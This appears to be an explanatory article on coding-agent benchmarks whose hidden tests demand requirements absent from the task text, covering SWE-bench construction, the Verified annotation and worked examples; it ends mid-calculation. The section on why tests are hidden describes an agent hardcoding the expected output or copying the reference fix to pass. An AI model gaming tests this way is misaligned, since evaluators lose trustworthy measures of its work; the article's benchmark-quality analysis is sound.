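# Underspecified coding tasks graded by hidden tests

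## How do hidden tests grade a coding agent, and when is a task underspecified?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit the files of a software project and run commands. Researchers usually evaluate these agents by giving them written programming tasks and running automated tests on the code they write. The agent does not see the tests while it works. This method works only if code that does what the task describes also passes the tests, which is often not the case. Some tests check for a function name, the wording of an error message or a behaviour that the task doesn't mention, so an agent can solve the stated problem and still fail.

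Much of what researchers know about this fault comes from SWE-bench and its descendants. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 past repairs and additions to twelve open-source Python projects into tasks for language models. The best model in its main comparison, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Scores have since risen sharply. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer tasks. As agents fail fewer tasks, it matters more whether the remaining failures are due to the agent or to a faulty task.

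### From a finished repair to a task

The tasks are built from ordinary open-source development on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue, a short description of the problem. A developer with a solution opens a pull request, which proposes changes to the project's code (its repository). The maintainers discuss the proposal, may ask for changes, and then merge or reject it. The proposed changes form a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.

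OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developer who fixed the bug added a test that checks whether `kernS` returns `2*x/(x-1)` for that input.

To find such cases in bulk, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. A script then split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch. All other changes became the reference fix, or gold patch, which is the repair the project's developers adopted. The task text is the title and body of the issue. Comments posted before the repair began went into a separate field, which the researchers did not show to the models.

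Next they added the new tests and ran the affected test files before and after applying the reference fix. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it are the evaluation tests (labeled FAIL_TO_PASS in SWE-bench). Tests that passed both times are the regression tests (PASS_TO_PASS), which catch patches that break something else. They dropped pull requests with no evaluation tests. The remaining tasks have a median of 140 words of issue text, one evaluation test and 51 regression tests.

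### What happens to the agent's patch

The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood just before the issue was fixed. The specification is everything the agent is told about the task. In SWE-bench, this is only the issue text. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements and notes on interfaces. The agent edits the code, and its edits become a patch, which the hidden tests then grade.

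1. The grading script restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs it in an environment suited to that version.
2. It applies the test patch, so that the developers' new and changed tests are in place.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit cleanly, the script tries to mend its formatting and applies it again.
4. It runs the tests and records a pass or a fail for each.
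5. It compares the record with the two lists. The task counts as resolved only if every evaluation test and every regression test passes, and a test missing from the record counts as a failure.

Leaderboards report an agent's resolve rate, the share of tasks it resolves. Tasks earn no partial credit. A patch that passes all 51 regression tests and eight of nine evaluation tests scores the same as an empty one, so a single stray assertion can fail a correct repair. If a test file imports a function under a name the agent did not choose, the file fails to load and every test in it counts as failed.

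### Why benchmarks hide the tests

An agent that could read the `kernS` test could pass it without fixing the bug, by adding a line that returns `2*x/(x-1)` for exactly that input. Hiding the test prevents this. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories from written descriptions, tells agents in its prompt that the tests are not in their container and that they should not look for them or special-case any of them. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) also uses hidden tests to measure generalisation. An automated developer works against 40 to 70% of the tests, and the pass rate on the rest shows how well the result generalises.

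The same goes for the reference fix, which an agent could copy. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) makes this point about Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, where the grading software copies the tests into the agent's environment only just before running them. SWE-bench has another reason to hide the tests. They came with the fix and did not exist when the user opened the issue, so a developer picking up the job would not have had them either.

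Because the tests are hidden, the agent cannot check its reading of the task against them, and in SWE-bench it cannot ask anyone for clarification. Whatever decides the grade therefore has to be available in the specification or the repository. Bercovich (2026) writes in *Good Benchmarks* that a task author need not tell the agent how the grading works, but the instructions must be complete enough that fulfilling them implies passing. As a rough check, he imagines two experts who read the task description and each write a grader. If the description is good, any solution that passes one grader also passes the other. The Terminal-Bench documentation similarly tells task authors to name any file or variable that the tests refer to.

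### Why tests from a pull request check too much

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, phrase the condition as a question. If competent developers who work in the repository each wrote a correct fix after reading the specification, without having seen the tests or the original fix, would all of their fixes pass?

Let C be the set of correct repairs and T the set of patches that pass the tests. Ideally, the two sets are identical. A patch in C but not in T is a false negative, a correct patch that fails the tests. A patch in T but not in C is a wrong repair that passes because the tests are too weak. SWE-bench's construction procedure ran the evaluation tests on only one member of C, the reference fix, so that is the only correct repair guaranteed to pass them.

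The people who wrote the tests weren't thinking of other fixes. They usually had the developer's fix in front of them and wanted to confirm that it worked. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for the developers who later screened the benchmark by hand, warn about this. If an issue reports a crash on empty input and the developer's fix returns an empty list, the natural test checks for an empty list, even though returning nothing might have served the user equally well. Such a test does no harm inside the project, because it is added with the fix and protects that choice from later changes. It becomes unfair only when someone uses it to grade code written by someone outside the project.

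Some of the choices were also made in discussion. OpenAI notes that people wrote these issues and pull requests to collaborate with each other, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that the issue text, the merged code and the tests may not match afterwards. In one scikit-learn task, the tests require the exact wording of a warning that contributors agreed on in the pull request's discussion, which the agent cannot read.

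Pull requests also often include work that isn't described in the issue. Jimenez and colleagues observed that many reference fixes improve the structure of the surrounding code and prevent future problems, whereas models tended to write short patches aimed only at the reported problem. The test patch includes any tests the developers wrote for the extra work. Sometimes that work is entirely separate, as in a SymPy pull request that fixed three issues, only one of which appears in the task.

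Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They reasoned that the names of new functions and classes are typically arbitrary, so even a human developer might be unable to pass a test that calls a newly invented name. They therefore searched the test logs from before the fix for ImportError and AttributeError, two Python errors that typically signal a missing name, and discarded any task that showed them. This filter was sensible but targeted only missing names. A test that requires a particular error message fails before the fix just as a fair test does, so the two can't be told apart from the log. The filter also didn't catch every missing name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task, still in the benchmark, whose tests import a function that the issue never mentions.

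### Hidden instances and hidden requirements

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in an appendix to *RELIC*, a paper about teams of coding agents, that a benchmark may hide test instances (the particular inputs, edge cases and test code) but not requirements. They were checking whether the failures on CooperBench, one of their benchmarks, were real. In CooperBench, two agents add two interacting features to the same repository, and the benchmark scores each pair of features.

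If a specification requires correct handling of all valid JSON, a common text format for data, a strange but valid JSON file that the agent has never seen is a fair test because the specification covers it. But if the specification asks only for JSON and CSV and the tests also check YAML, a third format, the agent is missing a requirement. This happens in a CooperBench task on the Python library outlines, where it affects three feature pairs. A requirement would also be missing if the specification asked for an error log and the tests accepted only one exact, unpublished sentence.

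Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs. In 111 of them they found a definite defect, such as a contradiction between specification and tests or an unpublished interface. Most of the others allow several readings, of which the tests accept only one. Du and colleagues had a stake in the exclusions because they were scoring their own system on the remaining pairs. On the pairs where they could compare all systems, the exclusions raised their system's pass rate from 63.0% to 79.1% and the strongest rival's from 63.5% to 74.4%. However, they also excluded 21 pairs that their system had passed, and the appendix gives the reason for every exclusion, so readers can dispute individual cases.

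A task is underspecified when its hidden tests enforce at least one requirement that the specification leaves out and that a competent developer could not infer from the specification and the repository. No specification states everything, and many unstated requirements are harmless because developers can infer them. Aggarwal and Hu, for instance, allow for a standard exception type or a pattern already present in the code.

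The fault has two main forms, and OpenAI has renamed both. An overly strict test, which OpenAI first called a narrow test, accepts one way of writing the fix and rejects other correct ones, as the test for the exact log sentence does. A wide test checks functionality that the specification doesn't require, such as YAML. OpenAI now calls this second fault an "underspecified prompt", which is a little unfortunate because an overly strict test also makes a task underspecified.

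For some tasks, publishing the missing requirement reveals the fix. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to prove their repairs correct, needs specifications that entail whatever the hidden tests check but reveal no more about the fix than the public issue does. For a minority of tasks, no specification can do both. One such task concerns the thresholds that scikit-learn returns along with a curve for evaluating classifiers.

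### A vague issue, a strict test and a hard task

The resolve rate doesn't show why an agent failed. OpenAI's annotation instructions distinguish the possible causes by having reviewers assess separately whether the issue text is clear enough for a meaningful attempt, whether the tests accept all reasonable solutions, and how long the task would take an experienced engineer.

The text of a vague issue leaves the developer unsure what to build, but this need not produce false negatives. If solutions based on any sensible reading can pass the tests, the agent only has to think more. False negatives arise when several readings are reasonable but only solutions based on one of them can pass.

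With a clear issue and an overly strict test, the developer knows what to build, builds it and fails anyway. This is harder to spot, since nothing in the issue looks wrong until someone lays the tests beside it. It is also common. Aggarwal and Hu found 112 SWE-bench tasks for which all three reviewers had rated the issue clear and the tests likely to reject valid solutions, with no other major problem on record. OpenAI's overall figures point the same way: reviewers flagged the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks they examined and the tests in 61.1%, so in at least 22.8% they objected to the tests and not to the text. Screening the issues for clarity would have let every one of those through. (The two faults can also coincide. The scikit-learn task with the unguessable warning is the instructions' own example of both.)

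A task can be hard without being underspecified. To keep the two separate, the instructions had reviewers estimate difficulty as if someone had already cleared up any vagueness about what the solution should do, leaving only how to do it. Harder tasks do seem to have strict tests more often. But when Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks of similar difficulty, those with suspected strict tests still had resolve rates more than 50 percentage points below the rest, at every difficulty level.

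Bercovich built a task that is hard to complete even though its instructions are plain and only a few short paragraphs long. The agent has to install Windows XP in a virtual machine, create an administrator account named `tb-admin` and leave the machine running at the login screen. It must take apart the installation disc, add a file that answers all the installer's prompts, rebuild the disc so that it boots, wait 30 to 60 minutes for the installation and restart the machine without the disc. If it forgets one setting, a dialogue box appears and the attempt fails. The tests look for twelve Windows system files on the virtual disk and compare a screenshot with reference images of the login screen. Both checks match what the instructions asked for. To confirm that the account exists, the tests also search the disk for the account's picture, which according to Bercovich appears only if certain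 setup scripts have run. An agent that created `tb-admin` another way might therefore fail even though it had followed the instructions.

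## What do hidden tests demand that the task never states?

Some unstated requirements concern a single name or sentence, while others amount to whole features. A few hidden tests contradict the specification. Depending on the kind of requirement, failures range from an error before any test runs to one wrong value in a patch that otherwise works.

### An exact message

In scikit-learn-14520, a user noticed that `TfidfVectorizer`, which turns documents into tables of word weights, accepts a `copy` argument but ignores it. The entire issue consisted of this observation, links to the two relevant lines of code (one of which always uses `copy=False`), and the question "Is there anything I am missing?"

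A developer could reasonably make the `copy` argument work, but the scikit-learn contributors decided to deprecate it. The hidden test, which OpenAI reproduces, calls the vectorizer with `copy=True` and checks for a `DeprecationWarning` containing two particular sentences, one about `copy` being unused and deprecated since version 0.22 and the other about backward compatibility ending in 0.24.

A patch that makes `copy` work fails the hidden tests because it raises no warning. A patch that deprecates the argument also fails if its warning uses wording that differs from the contributors', such as "`copy` has no effect and will disappear in version 0.24". A good developer might guess that the right response is a deprecation, but nobody could match the contributors' wording except by luck or by having seen the answer.

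### A new function or parameter

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, comes with `pyreverse`, which draws class diagrams. In pylint-4551, a user reported that `pyreverse` ignores type hints, the annotations that declare what kind of value a variable holds. For a constructor with the argument `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name. OpenAI notes that a correct fix doesn't need a function with this name. A developer could produce correct diagrams by extending the code that already collects a class's attributes, or by writing the same helper and calling it `read_type_hint`. With either fix, Python would raise an ImportError while loading the test file, before running any tests, so the log wouldn't show whether the diagrams were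 correct.

The task django-14725 omits the name of a parameter. In Django, a framework for building websites, a formset is a group of forms on one page, and a model formset lets people edit several database records at once. Graham reported in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation* that developers could not let people edit existing records without also letting them add new ones. Developers had been trying `extra=0`, but this only sets how many extra forms the page displays, so a visitor can still submit more.

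The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`. Graham put the words "edit only" in quotation marks when he described the problem, which hints at the name, but he never wrote that the solution should be a parameter or what to call it. Developers who knew Django well suggested other names. Rav (2016), in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, a message to Django's mailing list, proposed `can_create`. After the merge, another developer commented on Graham's ticket that `can_add` might be better because Django already has parameters beginning with `can_`.

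Suppose an agent writes the same code as the reference fix but follows the project's naming convention and calls the parameter `can_add`. Python rejects a call that uses an unknown argument, so a test that passes `edit_only` would stop with a TypeError. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved the task, but it had recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. An agent that chose the right name might still fail, because the developers added the argument to two related functions during the review, which agents can't read, and wrote tests for those as well.

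### An arbitrary return value

Django's `SelectDateWidget` lets a visitor enter a date by choosing a year, a month and a day separately. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that anyone could crash a page by requesting it with the year 1234567821345678. The widget passes the three numbers to Python's date constructor, which raises an OverflowError if one is too large, and no code catches the error. To reproduce the crash, Slak included a small page that returns "ok" if the form accepts the date and "not ok" if it doesn't.

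This became django-16667. A fix has to catch the error and return a value, but the ticket doesn't specify which one. The test accepts only the string `"0-0-0"`. As Aggarwal and Hu note, the widget already handled other invalid dates by returning the values the visitor had submitted. A fix that does the same here stops the crash, and Slak's page should return "not ok" with either fix, since neither string is a valid date. But this fix fails the test because it returns the submitted numbers instead of `"0-0-0"`. As with `can_add`, the existing code would lead a careful developer away from the answer the test accepts.

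In django-11790, a login form had stopped including the `maxlength` attribute in its HTML. The issue asks for the attribute back, but the hidden test checks for the integer 255 inside the form object. Aggarwal and Hu found patches that store the text `'255'` instead, as Django's own character field does. These patches fail even though they produce the same HTML.

### A different part of the code

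Django's `add` template filter adds two numbers or joins two strings. Paroz reported in *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string* that the filter returns an empty string if one of the two strings is lazy, because Python can't join an ordinary string to a lazy one. A lazy string is an object that stands in for text Django will work out later, such as a translation that depends on the visitor's language.

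The simplest repair is to have the filter turn lazy strings into ordinary ones before joining them. *Fixed #32208 -- Allowed adding lazy() objects*, by Paroz and a co-author, takes a more general approach and adds support for `+` to lazy objects themselves. This takes only a few lines and also fixes the filter. Because it makes other additions possible too, the change came with a test, `test_lazy_add`, which checks that a lazy 4 and a lazy 5 add up to 9.

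In the resulting task, django-13794, a fix inside the filter passes both of the filter's tests but fails `test_lazy_add` with a TypeError, because Python still can't add the two lazy integers. Paroz's ticket is only about strings in a template. Felisiak had earlier attached a test to *Ticket #32208* that would have been fair, since it joins an ordinary string to a lazy one through the filter. The requirement about integers appeared only after someone chose a particular fix.

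### Work from other issues

The SymPy pull request that fixed three issues at once became sympy-18199. It concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue in the task reports one missing solution. If a is divisible by p, then x = 0 solves the equation, but the function does not return it. The example is `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where 17² leaves no remainder on division by 17, and neither does 0⁵.

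An agent can fix the missing zero by checking whether a is divisible by p and returning 0 if so. But the pull request also made the function work for composite moduli, where p is not prime, which is a larger job. For example, x³ ≡ 0 (mod 8) has four solutions, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the check for zero finds only one of them. The tests cover all three issues, so a patch that only returns the missing zero still fails on the other two. OpenAI often saw models correctly implement the fix in the description and then fail the tests for the rest.

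In the SymPy task, the agent has no reason to write the extra code, whereas in the failure over `"0-0-0"` it had to return some value and chose a different one than the developers did.

### A specification that contradicts the tests

SWE-Bench Pro gives agents more text, which leaves fewer gaps but more room for mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of its tasks, taken from OpenLibrary. The agent has to write a method, `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, that turns a table-of-contents entry into a line of text, with vertical bars between parts such as the chapter title and the page number.

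The specification gives the exact format, including the spacing, with examples. An entry titled "Chapter 1" on page 1 should begin with one space, followed by a vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two spaces. OpenAI observes that a model that follows the instructions fails because of this one character. Unlike in the other tasks, the agent didn't have to guess at a missing requirement, and following the specification more closely would make it more certain to fail.

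Tasks built from unedited issues can have the same problem. In pylint-4661, a user asked pylint to stop keeping its data in `~/.pylint.d` and to follow a Linux convention that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The developers chose the cache folder instead, and the test requires it. Aggarwal and Hu found that none of the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed this task. Some of the failed patches used the location named in the issue.

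For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired edition of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or discarded 141 tasks mainly because of an unstated requirement and only 15 because of a contradiction. In one of the 15, from Proton's web clients, the interface notes say the function takes an `Element`, one part of a web page, but the test passes it a `Document`, the whole page.

The two groups are hard to separate, though. In a task on the security scanner vuls, the instruction is to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agent setups did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expects `Sample` because the reference fix removes the ending. Dan and colleagues class this as an unstated requirement, since the instruction has no rule about endings. But the agents also failed by following the instruction, as in the OpenLibrary task.

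### OpenAI's categories and their renaming

OpenAI introduced the categories of narrow and wide tests in February 2026, illustrating them with `get_annotation` and the SymPy task respectively. In July it renamed both categories and added two more. Misleading prompts point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests, as in the OpenLibrary task. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. Unlike the other faults, low coverage doesn't cause correct patches to be rejected, so a task can count as "broken" in the July audit even if its tests accept every correct patch.

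OpenAI changed one definition when it renamed the categories, though its footnotes describe only a relabeling. A wide test was any test of functionality that the description left out. The category that replaced it, the underspecified prompt, applies only when the omitted detail is "not reasonably inferable". This excludes harmless cases, such as a test for a companion feature that any developer would have added.

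The new wording still doesn't separate the two categories. It also fits `get_annotation`, OpenAI's own example of a narrow test, because a developer can't reasonably infer that name.

The test for lazy integers was hard to classify as wide or narrow, even in February. It is wide because it requires functionality that the ticket never requested, and narrow because in practice it rejects fixes made inside the filter. Aggarwal and Hu avoid this choice by grading severity, and their scale groups a test of a different code path with tests of private functions and internal state.

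OpenAI's reviewers evidently had similar trouble assigning labels. In the July audit, human reviewers were more likely than the automated pipeline to give a task several labels, and their judgments overlapped with the pipeline's categories in 74% of cases. The two methods agreed much more on whether a task was broken. "Not broken" was not the most common human answer for any of the flagged tasks. Someone deciding whether to trust a failed result can therefore rely more on OpenAI's verdict that a task is broken than on its label for the problem.

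### PAIChecker's five patterns

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared each pull request with its issue for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the discussions, code reviews and related changes as evidence. They found mismatches in 68 tasks (13.6%) and sorted them into five patterns. A task can fall under more than one pattern. They later built PAIChecker, a system of language-model agents that looks for the same patterns automatically.

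| Pattern | What went wrong | Verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Defective PR | The change introduced a new bug or was incomplete, and needed a later fix | 30 |
| PR Scope Creep | The change does more than the issue requests | 22 |
| Incomplete Specification | Later discussion supplied missing details or changed the request | 18 |
| Follow-up PR | The change corrects or completes an earlier one for the same issue | 3 |
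| Unspecified Literal | The tests require an exact value that the change introduced and the issue lacks | 1 |

PAIChecker's patterns and OpenAI's categories are most alike on scope creep. Wang and colleagues' example, sphinx-10614, has the same structure as the SymPy task, in that the pull request closes three issues but the agent sees only one. Most of the other patterns have no counterpart among OpenAI's categories. A follow-up can make a task easier because an earlier change has already done part of the work. A defective pull request may still have fair tests. In sympy-13852, for example, the merged change fixed the reported problem but caused random test failures that someone later had to repair.

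Only scope creep, incomplete specifications and unspecified literals directly concern requirements missing from the issue, so the 13.6% is not an estimate of how many Verified tasks are underspecified. These three labels cover at most 41 tasks, or 8.2%. Some defective pull requests might add to that number, since their tests can enforce buggy behavior.

On the other hand, the taxonomy has no pattern for missing names. A function name such as `get_annotation` isn't a value that a test compares with a result, and the pull request needn't do more than the issue requests. The pattern for incomplete specifications is unlikely to catch a missing name either, because Wang and colleagues apply it to missing details only where a maintainer asked the reporter for code to reproduce the problem, the actual behavior or the expected behavior. They reason that if an expert on the project can't understand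 the issue, a language model probably can't either. Relying on maintainers' requests makes the label more objective, but it detects vague issues better than unstated requirements, because a maintainer who is free to name a parameter has no reason to ask the reporter for a name.

A task can fit one of the patterns for a reason unrelated to its tests. Paroz, in *New FormSet.edit_only only set when formset created by modelformset_factory*, reported that the change behind django-14725 made Django crash when developers created formsets without `modelformset_factory`. Introducing a new bug fits the definition of a defective pull request, but that label doesn't show that the tests require a parameter the task never mentions. The tests would still require it if the change had introduced no bug.

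### Why only one unspecified literal?

The single task in the last row is astropy-13033. Its issue is a request for an error message that names the required columns missing from a table. The test requires one particular sentence, so a clear message with different wording fails. One such task in 500 seems very low, given that OpenAI found strict tests in about a third of the 138 Verified tasks it audited.

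The definition explains part of the difference. PAIChecker applies the label only if three conditions hold:

1. The tests assert a fixed value, such as a string, a number or an error message.
2. The pull request's code introduces that value as a new constant.
3. The value does not appear word for word in the issue.

Many strict tests don't meet these conditions. Tests of names and parameters fail the first condition, as does pylint-4661, whose test gets the expected folder by calling a function. The test of lazy integers asserts a fixed value, 9, but the reference fix contains only a general rule for addition, not that value. In django-11790, the disagreement is over whether to store 255 as a number or as text, and 255 is the field's existing length limit, not a new constant.

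Human screening probably explains more of the low rate in Verified. Wang and colleagues found unspecified literals in 15.9% of the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of Python tasks, and in 3.0% of the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. They attribute Verified's low rate to human curation, which is plausible, since OpenAI's annotators had to judge whether the tests would reject valid solutions. However, the labeling also differed, and Wang and colleagues may have missed some cases in Verified. They developed their categories while reading those tasks, whereas two annotators independently labeled the other collections with the finished categories.

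Wang and colleagues seem to have missed at least one such task. In django-16667, the test asserts the string `"0-0-0"`, which appears nowhere in Slak's ticket. The string has to come from the reference fix, because the oversized numbers that a visitor submits don't contain it. The task is in Verified and appears to meet all three conditions, but Wang and colleagues gave the label only to astropy-13033. There may be more like it, since Aggarwal and Hu's automated judges rated 78 Verified tasks as having tests that accept only one of several valid choices, such as a message, an order or a value.

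## How did the SWE-bench Verified annotation find these tasks?

Most of the evidence on how often hidden tests require too much goes back to a screening that OpenAI ran in 2024. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how much software work its models could do on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework for monitoring catastrophic risks. Impossible tasks would make the models look less capable than they were, so OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to have 93 developers with Python experience check a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. The 500 tasks OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also published the ratings for all 1,699, which other researchers have since reanalyzed.

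### How the developers rated a task

OpenAI's engineers first carefully labeled 50 tasks, then used them to train and test candidate annotators. Candidates had to pass the test but didn't need to know the projects in advance. Three annotators then rated each task separately. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an automated replacement for this kind of annotation, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours, or a little under half an hour per rating.

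OpenAI told the annotators to imagine an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the code but can't ask anyone for clarification. It also told them not to follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, since an agent would see neither. They rated the issue text first, then studied the reference fix and the new tests before rating the tests.

| Rating | Is the issue clear enough for a meaningful attempt? | Should all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
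|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, it is clear what a successful solution requires | Yes, the tests cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but also a sensible interpretation | The tests cover most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like | The tests may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand the request without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than what the issue is about |

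A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for the benchmark. The example in the instructions of a 2 for the issue and a 3 for the tests is the scikit-learn task with the unguessable warning.

In the instructions, OpenAI also told annotators that the most common problem was a test that relied on a new function, variable name or error message from the reference fix when the issue didn't mention it or gave it differently. Annotators had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters. They also reported any other major problem, estimated the task's difficulty and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

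The instructions were not entirely consistent about how strict to be, so a strict annotator and a lenient one could both claim to be following them. According to them, the method works only if the tests rely on no details missing from the issue. Taken literally, that rules out even a requirement that any competent developer would infer from the code. But the rating question was about reasonable solutions, all of which would meet such a requirement.

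### One objection was enough

OpenAI combined the three ratings by taking the most severe. If two annotators gave the tests a 0 and the third gave them a 2, OpenAI removed the task. It reasoned that people easily overlook a problem, so a problem should count even if only one annotator notices it. OpenAI accepted that this would also remove sound tasks.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose each annotator independently flags 10% of sound tasks by mistake and 70% of bad tasks correctly. The chance that none of the three flags a sound task is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the rule drops about 27% of sound tasks. The chance that all three miss a bad task is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the rule catches about 97% of bad tasks.

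That 97% assumes the annotators make mistakes independently. They read the same instructions and studied the same reference fix, so if one of them missed a fault, the others could easily miss it too. If they always missed the same tasks, three annotators would catch only 70% of bad tasks, the same as one. A milder case is more realistic. Suppose half of the bad tasks have obvious faults, which each annotator catches 95% of the time, and the other half have subtle ones, which each catches 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but about 8% of bad tasks now get past all three annotators, three times as many as before, and nearly all of these have subtle faults.

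### What the annotators found

At least one annotator rated the issue text 2 or 3 in 38.3% of the tasks, and the tests 2 or 3 in 61.1%. OpenAI removed the tasks with these ratings or other major problems, 68.3% in total, which left about 540. It then selected as many as possible of the remaining tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour, and filled the other places at random.

A task counts toward these percentages if even one of its three annotators flagged a problem, so they are not estimates of how many tasks are broken. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which uses the published ratings to develop an automated labeler, reports that all three annotators rated the issue unclear in only 61 tasks, less than 4% of the total. All three rated the tests unfair in 321 tasks, or 19%. The annotators therefore disagreed on at least one of the two questions for most of the tasks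 that OpenAI removed.

Oliva and colleagues measured the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They found 0.24 for the issue text (0.21 in another passage) and 0.41 for the tests, both below their minimum of about 0.67 for reliable labels. OpenAI's annotators don't seem to have been unusually careless, because Oliva and colleagues did no better when they applied the same rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym. Seven software engineering researchers spent about 882 hours over seven weeks, with two rating each task, and met at least weekly to discuss conflicts. Their agreement didn't reach the minimum in any week, and for the tests it once fell slightly below zero.

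Other benchmark builders have reused the rubric and removed a much smaller share of tasks. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven other programming languages, two annotators rated each of 2,456 tasks and then reviewed each other's work until they agreed on a label. About a third of the tasks failed. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which covers mobile apps, removed 24.8% of its 541 candidates. The issue text was the problem in 15.5% of all candidates and the tests in 18.3%, including some that failed on both. Settling disagreements by discussion probably explains part of the lower figure for Multi-SWE-bench. But the tasks also come from different projects and languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's rule.

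### What all three annotators missed

The rule misses any fault that no annotator reports. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two authors reread the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted. They discarded 148, mostly because the tests require an exact error message that the issue doesn't give.

This is many more than the invented rates would predict. Even if every task flagged for its tests was bad, three independent annotators who each catch 70% of bad tasks should have missed fewer than 30. Either the annotators caught much less than 70%, or they tended to miss the same kind of fault. The concentration of missed faults in error messages suggests the latter, although the instructions had told annotators to look for these. They sometimes did catch them. All three annotators objected to a Django task that asked only for the deprecation of a template filter, `length_is`,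 when its test required the exact warning.

The 148 probably include some false alarms, though. One of the paper's examples is a Django task in which a mistake on the command line of a management command produces a stack trace instead of a readable usage message. The test checks for an error saying that the argument `bar` has an "invalid int value". The issue doesn't contain this message, but it is the standard wording of `argparse`, the Python library on which Django's command parser is built. A fix that restores the normal error formatting should produce it automatically, so the annotators were probably right to accept the test. When OpenAI audited Verified again in 2026, however, it found other, real faults that the screening had missed.

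### Why the tests drew more objections than the issues

The question about the issue was easier to pass than the one about the tests, because an issue needs only one sensible interpretation, while the tests have to accept every reasonable solution. For example, Slak's report that a huge year number crashes a Django form gives a developer a good goal but doesn't specify what the code should return.

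The clearest cases are the 112 tasks Aggarwal and Hu identified in which all three annotators accepted the issue but rejected the tests. These are about a third of the 321 tasks whose tests all three rejected.

OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 61.1% had an objection to the tests, so at most 7.2% had an objection to the issue alone. For most of the vague issues, an annotator also objected to the tests.

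The size of the fix seems to matter more than the length of the issue. In tasks whose tests all three annotators rejected, the issue text averages 196 words and the reference fix 78 lines. In tasks whose tests all three accepted and the reanalysis kept, the averages are 187 words and 14 lines. A longer fix involves more decisions that a test can depend on, but people don't write proportionally longer issues.

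The procedure may also have made the issues look clearer than they were. Annotators were told to familiarize themselves with the pull request before rating the issue. Someone who has seen the developers' change may find a vague issue easy to understand, so annotators who had read only the issue might have flagged more than 38.3%.

Annotators could also see some things that a text-only agent couldn't. OpenAI clarified during the campaign that annotators should assume images embedded in an issue would be visible. In one matplotlib task, a user posts a screenshot of some code and asks what the parameters `False, 1` are for, which is hard to follow without the screenshot. The reanalysis removed 34 tasks that all three annotators had rated clear, mainly because essential information was available only through a link.

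### Did OpenAI remove impossible tasks or hard ones?

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified with several open-source scaffolds, the software that lets a model search and edit a repository. With the best scaffold, Agentless, GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. OpenAI took this as support for its suspicion that the original benchmark had underestimated what agents could do.

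Removing the harder tasks would also have raised the score, and the annotators did remove many of them. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a benchmark of JavaScript tasks involving images, compares difficulty estimates for the different sets. Lite is an earlier, smaller and easier selection from SWE-bench.

| Estimated time for an experienced developer | SWE-bench (1,699 rated tasks) | Lite (231 rated tasks) | Verified (500 tasks) |
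|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour, and only 45 of these are in Verified. Since OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could, the screening must have rejected nearly 90% of them, compared with about 63% of the shorter tasks.

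Even so, the larger share of easy tasks can't explain the whole rise. To see how much it could explain at most, assume that every task GPT-4o resolved on the original benchmark was in the easiest group. Its resolve rate in that group would then be

16 / 24.5 ≈ 65%.

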